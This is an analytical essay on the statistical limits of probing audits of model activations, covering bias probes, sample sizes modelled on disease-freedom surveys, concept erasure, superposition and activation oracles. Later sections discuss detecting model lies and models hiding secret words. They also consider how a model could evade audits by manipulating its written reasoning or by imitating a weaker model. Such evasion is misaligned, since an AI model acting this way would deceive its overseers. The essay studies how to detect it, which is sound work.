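*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical auditor who wants to certify that a language model doesn't encode gender stereotypes. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", a linear probe has an AUC of 1.0. On a realistic collection, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model scores 0.70. On a hundred sentences that mention demographic attributes even less often, it scores 0.55. With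 50 examples per group, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so 0.55 is consistent with guessing.

The three cases use the same model but differ in the number of inputs and in the marked fraction, which is the share of inputs that carry any evidence of the concept. A sentence without evidence can still have a label. For example, "The doctor was tired" may describe a woman, but neither a reader nor a probe can tell from the sentence.

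Hai and Li represent this with clusters of activations. A fraction m of the inputs are marked, and these form two clusters, one for each label, separated by s. The remaining inputs are neutral and, whatever their labels, form a third cluster midway between the other two. All three clusters have the same spread.

To find the best possible AUC, draw one positive and one negative at random. With probability m², both are marked, and their mean scores are s standard deviations apart. With probability 2m(1 − m), only one is marked, and the means are s/2 apart. With probability (1 − m)², both are neutral, and either is equally likely to score higher. Adding the three cases gives

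best AUC = m² Φ(s/√2) + 2m(1 − m) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − m)²/2.

For m = 0.3 and s = 8, the AUC is 0.754. Increasing the separation further barely raises it, because even with infinite separation the AUC can't exceed 1/2 + m(2 − m)/2, or 0.755. A score of 0.70 on the realistic collection is therefore compatible with a model that separates the genders perfectly whenever the text mentions them. The score of 1.0 on the paired sentences is not very informative either, because any separation above about 4 gives an AUC that rounds to 1, so such a test can't rank models.

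A more complicated probe can't beat this limit. Let v be the linear score, measured from the midpoint. The ratio of the probability of an activation among positives to its probability among negatives is

[m e^(v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − m] / [m e^(−v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − m].

As v increases, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so ranking inputs by v orders them the same way as ranking them by this ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking has higher sensitivity at any false positive rate. The argument requires the neutral cluster to lie exactly midway between the others. Otherwise, a nonlinear probe could do slightly better.

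### How large the marked fraction must be

Suppose the auditor has 300 held-out inputs, half of them positive, and tests whether the AUC is above chance at the 5% level. For a probe with no information, the AUC's standard deviation σ₀ is 0.0334, so the test detects a signal when the AUC exceeds 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.0334 = 0.555. For 80% power, the expected AUC has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher. Hai and Li's detection condition is therefore

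best AUC − 1/2 ≥ (1.645 + 0.842) σ₀ = 0.083.

With s = 8, the left side is 0.995m − 0.495m². It reaches 0.083 when m is about 0.087, so the audit needs about 26 marked inputs out of 300.

Hai and Li also give a shorter formula, m ≈ 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842)/(s√n), which gives 0.037, or 11 marked inputs. That answer is wrong here because the formula assumes that the AUC rises in proportion to s, which is true only for small separations. At s = 8 the AUC has levelled off, and the test's real power at a marked fraction of 0.037 is less than 30%. They note the levelling off in their appendix and give a separate approximation for large separations, but the exact condition covers both cases, so an auditor should use that.

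Even 80% power is fairly low for a negative finding, since the audit would miss the signal one time in five. For 95% power, the marked fraction has to be about 0.117. Hai and Li's figure of 0.05 to 0.06 for 300 inputs corresponds to only 50% power.

If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe trained on another class has an effective separation of s times the alignment between the two classes. At an alignment of 0.5, the marked fraction needed for 80% power rises only from 0.087 to 0.103, because an effective separation of 4 is still large. At an alignment of 0.1, it rises to about 0.38. So a null result from a poorly aligned probe rules out very little, even if a well-aligned probe could easily separate the concept.

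Hai and Li describe the threshold as a level below which "no audit can distinguish probe output from chance", but their theorem covers only tests based on the AUC. Suppose 12 of the 300 inputs are marked, six in each group, and the auditor already has the ideal probe. The AUC test would detect the signal about one time in three. But around ten of the marked inputs would score more than three standard deviations from the neutral mean, compared with about one of the 288 neutral inputs. If ten of these 11 extreme inputs were on the side that matched their label, the probability of a result at least this good by chance would be 0.6%. When evidence is rare but strong, a test of the extreme scores can be much more powerful than one that averages over the whole ranking.

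### Six models and four attributes

Hai and Li tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "man" or "woman". They also wrote 680 neutral sentences with the same contexts, using "person" or "individual", and labelled them at random. In cross-validation, they kept sentences with the same context together.

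When every sentence was marked, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000, although the estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40. When 30% of 300 sentences were marked, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula predicts about 0.755, and Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to probes trained on limited data. They predicted each combination's curve across nine marked fractions from the separation measured on fully marked data, with a median error of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.048.

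The fit is good, but it is a weaker test of the theory than it seems. The separations are so large that the formula predicts nearly the same curve for all 24 combinations. The random labels also guaranteed the main assumption, that neutral sentences carry no information about the label. The experiment therefore confirms that adding uninformative inputs lowers the AUC by the expected amount, but it doesn't show that real text is as uninformative as the neutral sentences.

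As predicted, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. In 72 comparisons on the language models, a small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 only four times, and a kernel classifier never did. Both usually did worse because they needed more data. In simulations with known separation, learned linear probes needed a marked fraction 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold to reach 50% power. The threshold therefore underestimates the fraction needed when the signal is weak and the probe is learned from few examples.

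#### Calibrating the null

The standard deviation σ₀ is exact for one fixed probe tested on one held-out sample. Hai and Li instead pooled the scores from five-fold cross-validation and repeated this with five random splits. They ran this procedure on pure noise to measure its false alarm rate. When they treated the five splits as independent, the rate was 22% to 32% instead of the intended 5%. It was still 7% to 11% when they averaged the splits and used the ordinary σ₀, because probes trained on overlapping data make correlated errors.

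They therefore multiplied σ₀ by 1.4, which brought the rate down to between 2% and 4%. The correction reduces power. In the example with 300 inputs, the marked fraction needed for 80% power rises from 0.087 to 0.124, and keeping it at 0.087 would take about 590 inputs. An auditor who uses a single held-out sample avoids this loss of power.

#### When neutral text is not neutral

Sentences without a gender marker may still carry gender stereotypes. Hai and Li took neutral sentences about 16 professions and labelled each by whether mostly men or mostly women do the job. Probes trained only on sentences with explicit gender markers predicted these labels with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.87, while those trained directly on the neutral sentences predicted them perfectly.

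In a real corpus, labels may follow such stereotypes. When the researchers made the labels of neutral sentences agree with the stereotype three-quarters of the time, the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 even when very few sentences were marked. Counting explicit mentions therefore underestimates the evidence available to a probe, and an auditor can mistake a probe that detects a stereotype for one that detects gender.

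Artificial text also exaggerates the separation. When a language model paraphrased the marked sentences, the separation fell by 43% to 76%. For gender in Qwen, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. An auditor who uses a separation measured on templates to plan an audit of ordinary text would overestimate the audit's power.

### From no hits to a bound on the base rate

In the gender example, the auditor has labels for the test inputs, but an auditor searching for an unseen concept usually has only flagged inputs for people to check. If the reviewers confirm none of them, the auditor must work out how common the concept could still be.

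Veterinary scientists have worked for decades on how much a negative result rules out, because countries that trade in animals have to show that their herds are free of certain diseases. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, point out that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Investigators therefore start from the hypothesis that the disease is present at or above a chosen level, called the design prevalence, and try to reject it. If the sample is small, they can't conclude that the disease is rarer than this. The usual test of a probe starts from the opposite hypothesis, that there is no signal, and a small sample makes that hypothesis easy to keep.

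Let p be the base rate the auditor wants to rule out and S the sensitivity. A random input has the concept and gets flagged with probability pS, so the chance of no hits in n inputs is (1 − pS)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − pS) ≈ 3/(pS).

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), a collection of formulas for animal health surveys, gives the exact version. To rule out a base rate of 0.1%, an auditor needs about 5,000 inputs at a sensitivity of 0.6, or about 30,000 at a sensitivity of 0.1. The formula also works in reverse, so an auditor who finds no hits in 10,000 inputs at a sensitivity of 0.6 can rule out base rates above 0.05%.

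If the collection is finite, slightly fewer inputs are enough. In a log of 20,000 responses, a base rate of 0.1% means 20 positives, and Sergeant's approximation for this case gives about 4,600 inputs at a sensitivity of 0.6. At a sensitivity of 0.1, however, even a probe run on the entire log has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing all 20 positives, so the auditor can reach only 88% confidence.

The probability that the model lacks the concept after a negative result depends on what the auditor believed beforehand as well as on the confidence level, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% probability that the concept is absent. Suppose the model either has the concept at the design prevalence or doesn't have it at all. If the auditor initially thought these were equally likely, a negative result at 95% confidence raises the probability that the concept is absent from 50% to 95%. If the auditor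 initially thought there was a 90% chance that the concept was present, the same result raises the probability of absence only from 10% to 69%.

### The sensitivity of the whole procedure

The formula treats false alarms as harmless because it assumes reviewers will recognise them. But reviewers can also reject a real case. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US animal health agency APHIS, therefore defines sensitivity as the probability that the *entire* testing process detects an infected animal, and warns that confirming positives more strictly lowers it. If a probe flags 60% of deceptive responses and reviewers confirm 70% of those, the sensitivity is 0.42, and the number of inputs needed rises from 5,000 to about 7,100. Sensitivity could fall much further for strategic deception, which reviewers often can't confirm.

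Auditors who don't check the flagged responses need far more data. A probe with a 1% false positive rate flags about 50 of 5,000 clean responses, with a standard deviation of 7. If the concept were present in 0.1% of responses, the probe would flag only three more. Distinguishing the two cases with 95% confidence and 80% power would take roughly 180,000 responses and an extremely precise estimate of the false positive rate.

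*A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) derives an exact method for finite populations and tests that produce both false positives and false negatives. An auditor can use it to calculate the largest number of positive results that still supports a claim of rarity. A disease-free population may still fail such a survey. One design in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses a test with 98% specificity and allows at most eight positives in 500 samples. A region with no disease would average ten false positives and pass only 33% of the time. With 5,000 samples and a limit of 120 positives, it would pass 98% of the time.

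The sensitivity is usually the least certain number. If the auditor uses the worst held-out class's score, say 0.25, ruling out a base rate of 0.1% takes about 12,000 inputs. Johnson and colleagues (2004) instead describe the uncertainty with a probability distribution and calculate the sample size from that. Suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Using the average, 0.5, gives about 6,000 inputs. Averaging the chance of finding nothing over the two possibilities gives about 23,000, because nearly all the risk of missing the concept comes from the possibility that the sensitivity is 0.1.

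An auditor who has no estimate of sensitivity can't put a bound on how common the concept is. The sensitivity could be zero, in which case there would be no hits however many inputs the auditor checked and however common the concept was.

### Which inputs the auditor samples

The formula also assumes that the inputs are an independent random sample of the population the claim is about. Suppose the auditor collects 100 responses in each of 50 scenarios, and the model is deceptive in 2% of scenarios, where it lies in 5% of its responses. The overall base rate is 0.1%, so at a sensitivity of 0.6, 5,000 independent responses would give 95% confidence. With 100 responses per scenario, the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting any given deceptive scenario, but only a 62% chance of getting at least one hit across all 50, mostly because the sample may contain no deceptive scenario. Taking one response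 from each of 5,000 scenarios would bring the chance of at least one hit back to 95%.

Oversampling the prompts most likely to involve the concept can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose one kind of prompt accounts for 10% of use, and the concept is ten times as common there as elsewhere. An overall base rate of 0.1% then implies a rate of about 0.53% for those prompts. About 950 of them would be as informative as 5,000 random ones, according to Sergeant's formulas for risk-based surveys. That saving depends on the tenfold figure, which is hard to justify for behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

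### Trading access for data

A company may let outside auditors read a model's outputs but not its activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far other resources can make up for limited access. In their main language-model experiment, the researchers trained small neural networks to detect instructed lies in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the number of training transcripts, the size of the detector and what it could access, from the text of the reply to its word probabilities and then to hidden layers.

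Access to the hidden layer nearest the output mattered most, raising the AUC by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the detectors reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035. For Mistral, however, additional layers kept improving the results, and more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers.

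An auditor can convert these AUCs into the number of inputs an audit would need. The table assumes Gaussian scores, a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers who make no mistakes, and a base rate of 0.1% that the auditor wants to rule out with 95% confidence.

| Detector | AUC | Sensitivity | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.30 | 9,900 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.37 | 8,200 |
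| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 0.72 | 4,200 |
| 3,000 transcripts, full access | 0.99 | 0.83 | 3,600 |
| The same, on types of lie absent from training | 0.67 | 0.04 | 68,000 |

For familiar lies, an auditor without access to activations could compensate by checking two to three times as many responses. Unfamiliar lies are a much bigger problem, and more training data of the same kind didn't solve it. For detectors with access to hidden layers, it lowered the average AUC on new types of lie by 0.015 to 0.028, probably because the detectors became more specialised. On one type, where the model picks a wrong answer because the right one might help someone do harm, the AUC fell to about 0.5 (chance) in two models. The average of 0.67 includes cases like this, for which no practical number of inputs would be enough.

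The best trade also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Goyal and colleagues ran two other experiments on small classifiers. In one, auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, and they gained more from extra queries and larger detectors than from access to the classifier's internals. In the other, a developer secretly reported the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction detected this no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5 regardless of the amount of data. A regulator deciding how much access to give auditors therefore has to know which claims the auditors will be asked to support.

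### Wording a negative finding

Disease surveys are a good pattern to follow because they state every assumption next to the result. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan to test for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste. The plan assumes a population of 5,000, a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.999 and a design prevalence of 10%. If 29 random samples are all negative, the surveyors can reject a prevalence of 10% at the 5% level. 29 samples are enough only because the test is excellent and 10% is a high prevalence. Since the plan states the 10% figure, readers can judge for themselves whether it is too high.

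Auditors should also allow a third verdict besides "found" and "rare". *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*, which uses Cameron and Baldock's method, treats the evidence as insufficient if the results are compatible with both infection at the design prevalence and a lower rate. Hai and Li likewise recommend calculating the required sample size before the audit and reporting "underpowered" if the available data fall short.

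For an imaginary audit, a negative finding might read:

The auditors ran the probe on 12,000 responses, drawn independently and at random from the model's use in June. The probe flagged 131 of them. Two reviewers checked every flagged response and found no case of the model lying about whether it had completed a task. On the hardest of eight kinds of lie held out of the probe's training, the probe and reviewers together detected 25% of known cases. If they detect at least 25% of lies about completing tasks, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of responses like these contain such lies. If the detection rate is only 5%, the same result rules out only rates above 0.5%.

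Without the test on held-out lies, the auditors would have no basis for the last three sentences. They would have to write instead, "We do not know what share of such lies this method detects, so finding none does not let us set an upper limit on how common they are."

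## Whether a probing audit can certify absence

The imaginary auditors' upper limit on how often a model lied depended on a detection rate measured on other lies. A developer who has tried to remove a concept from a model, or keep it out, often wants to make the stronger claim that the model doesn't represent the concept at all.

Showing that a concept is present in a model's activations is much easier than showing that it is absent. One probe that works on held-out examples is enough to show that the activations distinguish lies from honest answers (although incidental features of the input can sometimes distinguish them too). To show that they don't, an auditor has to rule out every way of reading every activation. A 500-token response from a 32-layer model produces 16,000 activation vectors, one per layer for each token. Any of them could carry the distinction in a form that the probe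 misses, perhaps only on inputs that nobody tried.

### What equal means rule out

A proof of absence exists for linear probes at a single layer. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same with and without the concept. The result holds for every loss that is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the predictor's score, including the one in logistic regression. Researchers call this inability to beat a constant guess linear guardedness.

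Suppose both groups have the same mean activation μ. A linear probe's average score over a group is the score of the group's mean activation, so both groups have the average score w · μ + b. If the penalty is convex, then by Jensen's inequality the average penalty over a group is at least the penalty at the group's average score. A constant predictor that gives every input the score w · μ + b therefore does at least as well as the probe.

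Now suppose that the means differ, and let q be the base rate. The best constant predictor gives every input the probability q. Starting from that predictor, where w = 0, the slope of the average logistic penalty with respect to the weights is

q(1 − q)(μ₋ − μ₊).

This isn't zero, so a small step in the opposite direction, μ₊ − μ₋, lowers the penalty and gives a probe that beats the constant. The difference-of-means probe points in the same direction.

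If the two groups have equal means in one class, transfer into that class is also limited, because a linear probe will give both groups the same average score there no matter where it was trained.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase concepts. Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋, let μ be the overall mean and Σ the covariance of all the activations, and let v = Σ⁻¹δ. For a concept that is either present or absent, their method replaces each activation x with

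x − δ × [v · (x − μ)] / (v · δ).

This makes the two means equal and changes the activations as little as possible on average. When they applied the method to BERT's activations for short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict a person's gender better than chance. Its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What equal means leave open

The theorem limits only the average penalty, so a linear score can still separate the classes well when their means are equal. Suppose that along some direction every negative scores 0, 90% of positives score 1, and the other 10% score −9. Both means are 0, so if the means are also equal along every other direction, logistic regression can't achieve a lower average penalty than a constant prediction. Yet a threshold at 0.5 flags 90% of the positives and none of the negatives, and the AUC is 0.9. Real activations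 are seldom so lopsided, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point, that equal means don't force every linear score to have an AUC of 0.5.

Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide large differences within its classes. In the square of number comparisons, the true and the false statements both have the mean (0, 0), so no linear probe beats guessing on the pooled statements, although for each wording, a linear probe can separate true from false perfectly.

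He and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid when the concept is correlated with something the activations have to keep. They studied chest X-rays, where the activations should reveal a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a common treatment for one. Suppose that the mean activation depends only on the diagnosis, and equals m₁ with a collapsed lung and m₀ without. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those who have a tube, and π₀ the share among those who don't. The overall means with and without a tube then differ by

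(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

If tubes and collapsed lungs are correlated, this can be zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear probe detects the collapsed lung either. An eraser that equalises the means over all patients must therefore either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

After He and colleagues applied LEACE to the X-rays, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients who shared a diagnosis. A test on all patients suggested that the erasure had worked, since the classifier predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. The biographies gave a similar result. Within a profession, the profession classifier's sensitivity differed between men and women by 0.198 before the erasure and by 0.084 after it, but the difference rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased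 activations. Those activations must still have varied with gender among people in the same profession. Auditors should therefore test for a concept within each class as well as in the pooled data.

A result at one layer doesn't cover the next one either. If a layer encodes the two features of the number comparisons and the next layer multiplies them, truth becomes linearly separable there. To erase parts of speech throughout LLaMA-7B, a language model, Belrose and colleagues had to work from the first layer to the last, refitting the eraser at each layer to activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. An older eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so much of the damage from an erasure may have little to do with the concept.

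Sampling noise keeps estimated means from being exactly equal, so an auditor can show only that the true difference is probably small. Computing the two means also requires labelled examples, which an auditor searching for an unseen concept doesn't have.

### Nonlinear readers

An auditor could add nonlinear classifiers, but research on erasure suggests that it is hard to know how many are enough. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed gender from activations well enough to defeat a classifier with a particular kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers still recovered it. Changing the kernel, or even its settings, changes which features of the activation the classifier can use, so success against one kernel doesn't carry over to others. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open.

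*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods for erasing gender or race from BERT's activations on three datasets. It reports the highest accuracy that any of several nonlinear classifiers reached when predicting the erased concept from the activations. With the best earlier method, that accuracy was still 8 to 12 percentage points above chance in the ordinary model and 12 to 14 points above in a fine-tuned one. The paper's own method reduced it to about chance.

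The method minimises a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the activation and the concept are fully independent. But that guarantee holds only when the measure is computed from the true distribution. With a finite sample, a complicated enough function can fit a pattern even between independent quantities, so the method has to assume that any real dependence is reasonably smooth.

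No finite list of classifiers can prove that a concept is absent. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. Every practical classifier would then score at chance.

Ordinary training is unlikely to encrypt a concept in a model's activations. If no feasible computation can extract the concept, the model's later layers can't use it either, unless they hold the key. An auditor who cares about what the model *does* with a concept therefore needs to show only that no reader about as powerful as the rest of the network can extract it. The set of such readers is much smaller than the set of all possible readers, but far larger than the set of linear probes.

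### States that a probe merges

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general argument that applies to any type of classifier. Any observer sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart, so its conclusions must be the same for every input in a group.

For example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 0) and (3, 5), and a probe has the weights (1, 0). Both activations get a score of 3. Different scores would prove that the activations differ, because the same activation always gets the same score, but activations can also differ when their scores are equal, as they do here. When activations have 4,096 dimensions, a single linear probe detects differences only along the direction of its weights and misses any difference that lies entirely in the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to it.

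A second probe with weights (2, 0) wouldn't help, because it merges the same pairs, but one with weights (0, 1) would separate the two prompts. Mahran proves that an extra monitor lets a group of monitors distinguish more only if it separates a pair that all the others merge. Ten probes trained on the same data with the same method may therefore distinguish little more than one would.

The argument is sound, but it shows less about concepts than it seems to. An auditor with 4,096 independent linear probes could recover the whole activation from their outputs. Those outputs would also differ between almost any two prompts, because different words nearly always produce different activations. The auditor wants to know whether the differences follow the concept across many inputs, which is a statistical question. Mahran's theory is about exact differences between pairs of inputs, and he accepts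 that a model can distinguish two inputs without being able to make use of the distinction.

We can sometimes prove from a model's architecture, without a probe, that a concept is absent from an activation, because the architecture guarantees that the activation is the same whatever the concept's value. For example, a language model that reads from left to right computes the activation at "doctor" in "The doctor said she" before it reads "she", so that activation can't depend on the pronoun.

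### Concepts that share dimensions

Language models may represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Every linear probe can then fail to detect a concept, even one that has a fixed direction.

In a toy example, each activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and encodes up to two of three concepts. Concept 1 adds (1, 0) to the activation, concept 2 adds (1, 1), and concept 3 adds (−1, 1). An auditor trains a probe for concept 1 on data in which concepts 1 and 3 never occur together, and finds that the score x − y with a threshold of 0.5 classifies this data perfectly.

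| Concepts present | Activation | Score x − y | Flagged? | Concept 1 present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −2 | no | no |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 2) | −2 | no | no |
| 1 and 3 (not in the training data) | (0, 1) | −1 | no | yes |

The probe misses concept 1 when it occurs with concept 3. No other linear probe can classify all seven rows correctly either, because the activation for that pair, (0, 1), is halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and concept 1 is absent at both of those points. A linear probe's score at (0, 1) is always the average of its scores at the other two, so if both of those scores are below the threshold, the score at (0, 1) is too. All seven activations are different, however, so a nonlinear rule could identify concept 1 every time.

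Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe such concepts as linearly represented but not linearly accessible. They simulated the problem with 50 to 10,000 concepts and tested probes on combinations absent from the training data. They favour sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concepts that together explain each activation. Given every concept's true direction, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate in simulations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the probe.

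How serious the problem is depends on how many concepts are present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares the number of dimensions that linear and nonlinear readers need. When k of m concepts are present, a nonlinear reader needs roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, and a linear one needs roughly (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, with 100 of a million concepts present, the nonlinear reader needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. These figures are only rough because they ignore constant factors.

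The larger requirement applies only if one linear reader has to be accurate on *every* combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for any particular combination, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that average accuracy can behave differently from the worst case. Superposition is therefore a reason to expect a linear reader to fail on particular combinations while most inputs remain readable. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because an unseen concept may well appear in a combination that the training data lacked.

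There is little evidence from real language models. On eight text datasets, sparse coding on activations from Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.8% accuracy and linear probes averaged 95.6%. But the training and test texts had the same mix of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text. Superposition could explain why a probe misses a concept, but nobody has shown that it is a common cause in practice.

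### After a concept has been removed

A developer who has removed a concept from a model usually still has the original model, which is a good source of labelled activations. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used original models in this way to audit text-to-image diffusion models. They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts.

They first checked that the original model drew the concept on request and that the edited model didn't. They recorded the original model's activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and chose a few dozen features that responded strongly to the concept in the original model and much less in the edited one. During generation, they added the original model's response on those features to the edited model's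 activations, without changing its weights or the prompt. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

The table gives the share of test images in which a detector found the concept again, as a range across the audited erasure methods.

| Concept | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.44 |
| Cat | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
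| Nudity | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Style of Seurat | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Pikachu | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Style of Monet | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An auditor who saw only the edited models' ordinary output would have concluded that the bicycle was gone. The figures are somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues chose the layers in two ways for each audit and reported whichever gave the stronger result on the test images. Some of the images also showed only textures or parts of the concept.

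Recovery doesn't prove that the edited model had kept the concept, because the added values come from the original model and may supply the missing information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the edited model still responds to the direction. They also say that failed recoveries rule out only the direction and strength they tested. The result for Monet is weaker still, because even the original model produced a recognisable Monet in only 47% of images.

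The corresponding test in a language model is to run the original model's probe on the edited model. If the probe works, the edited activations still encode the distinction. If it fails, the edit may have removed the concept or only rotated its direction, so the auditor should also train a new probe on the edited model.

### Concepts kept out of the training data

If developers filter a concept out of the training data, there may be no earlier model that represents it. Probes can then lead to the opposite error, where they seem to detect a concept that the model never learned.

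Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show this with a skin-cancer classifier. They added an artificial mark, resembling the view through a microscope lens, to test images. The classifier had never seen the mark in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. A linear probe still assigned the mark up to 12% of the total importance across all concepts, and this share grew as the mark correlated more strongly with melanoma in the test images.

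Their own method divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once, so it attributes little variance to a concept when another explains that variance better. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the mark. The mark accounted for some of the variance in the early layers simply because it was visible in the images, and the later layers filtered it out.

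The same confusion could arise in a language model. Suppose developers remove every text about a toxin from the training data, but the auditor's prompts still contain the toxin's name. A probe can learn to recognise the name's tokens in the activations, so it could succeed even if the model had learned nothing about the toxin. In a fairer test, the auditor would train the same kind of probe on each of two models whose training data differed only in whether they included those texts, using prompts that describe the toxin without naming it.

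The method of Rane and colleagues also measures how much of the variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. In principle, an auditor could use this to detect that the list is missing something, but a language model's activations vary for many reasons, so the unexplained share would almost certainly be large whether or not the model had a hidden goal.

### An oracle that misses its own concept

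Some auditors use an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The auditor needs no labelled examples of the concept, because they can ask the oracle what the other model is hiding.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, each model had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Oracles trained on a model's own activations were the worst at reading it. The effect was clearest for models trained to give hints about the word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the word 94% of the time. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word, or 51% if close associations counted as correct. For models trained to refuse all questions about the word, every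 oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

The 94% result shows that the activations contained the word, so the failure was in the specialised oracle. Linear probes also identified the secret word almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence. The probes were trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could have learned to recognise the model instead of the word. Other probes found the word in the failing oracle's activations, which suggests that the oracle represented the word but didn't report it.

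A plausible reason is that the word influenced nearly all of the activations in the oracle's training but was seldom the right answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an auditor who adapts an oracle to a suspect model could make the oracle miss any concept that is always present in that model's activations. Training the audited model may also make its activations harder to probe, whether or not anyone intends that.

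### When a bounded claim is enough

Few decisions require proof of absence. Suppose a company wants a model to handle refunds, and its staff check the larger ones. The company may only need to know that the model lies about refunds in fewer than one response in a thousand, and an audit with a known detection rate can support that claim.

Using several instruments helps if they fail on different cases. Suppose each of three instruments misses 20% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.8%. But if all three miss the same 15% of cases, perhaps because they are all linear, then together they miss about 15%. A linear probe, an oracle and a test of the model's behaviour will probably share fewer failures than three probes would. Mahran adds a reason to combine sources when a model may be trying to deceive. If the auditor checks whether the sources agree, a model that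 can manipulate one source, such as its written reasoning, can hide only distinctions that all the other sources miss.

Behavioural tests alone can't settle what a probing audit leaves uncertain. A model that can't tell two inputs apart will fail any test that requires different answers to them, but so may a model that can tell them apart and answers as if it couldn't. If the second model imitates a weaker one exactly, no behavioural test will expose it. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour has to assume the model is cooperating.

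Planted concepts are the best support for the practical view. The researchers discovered the oracles' blind spot because they had chosen the secret words themselves. Planting a concept as a positive control can reveal such a failure before an auditor relies on the method. The auditor should also test a copy of the model that went through similar fine-tuning without the concept, to check that the method isn't just detecting fine-tuning.

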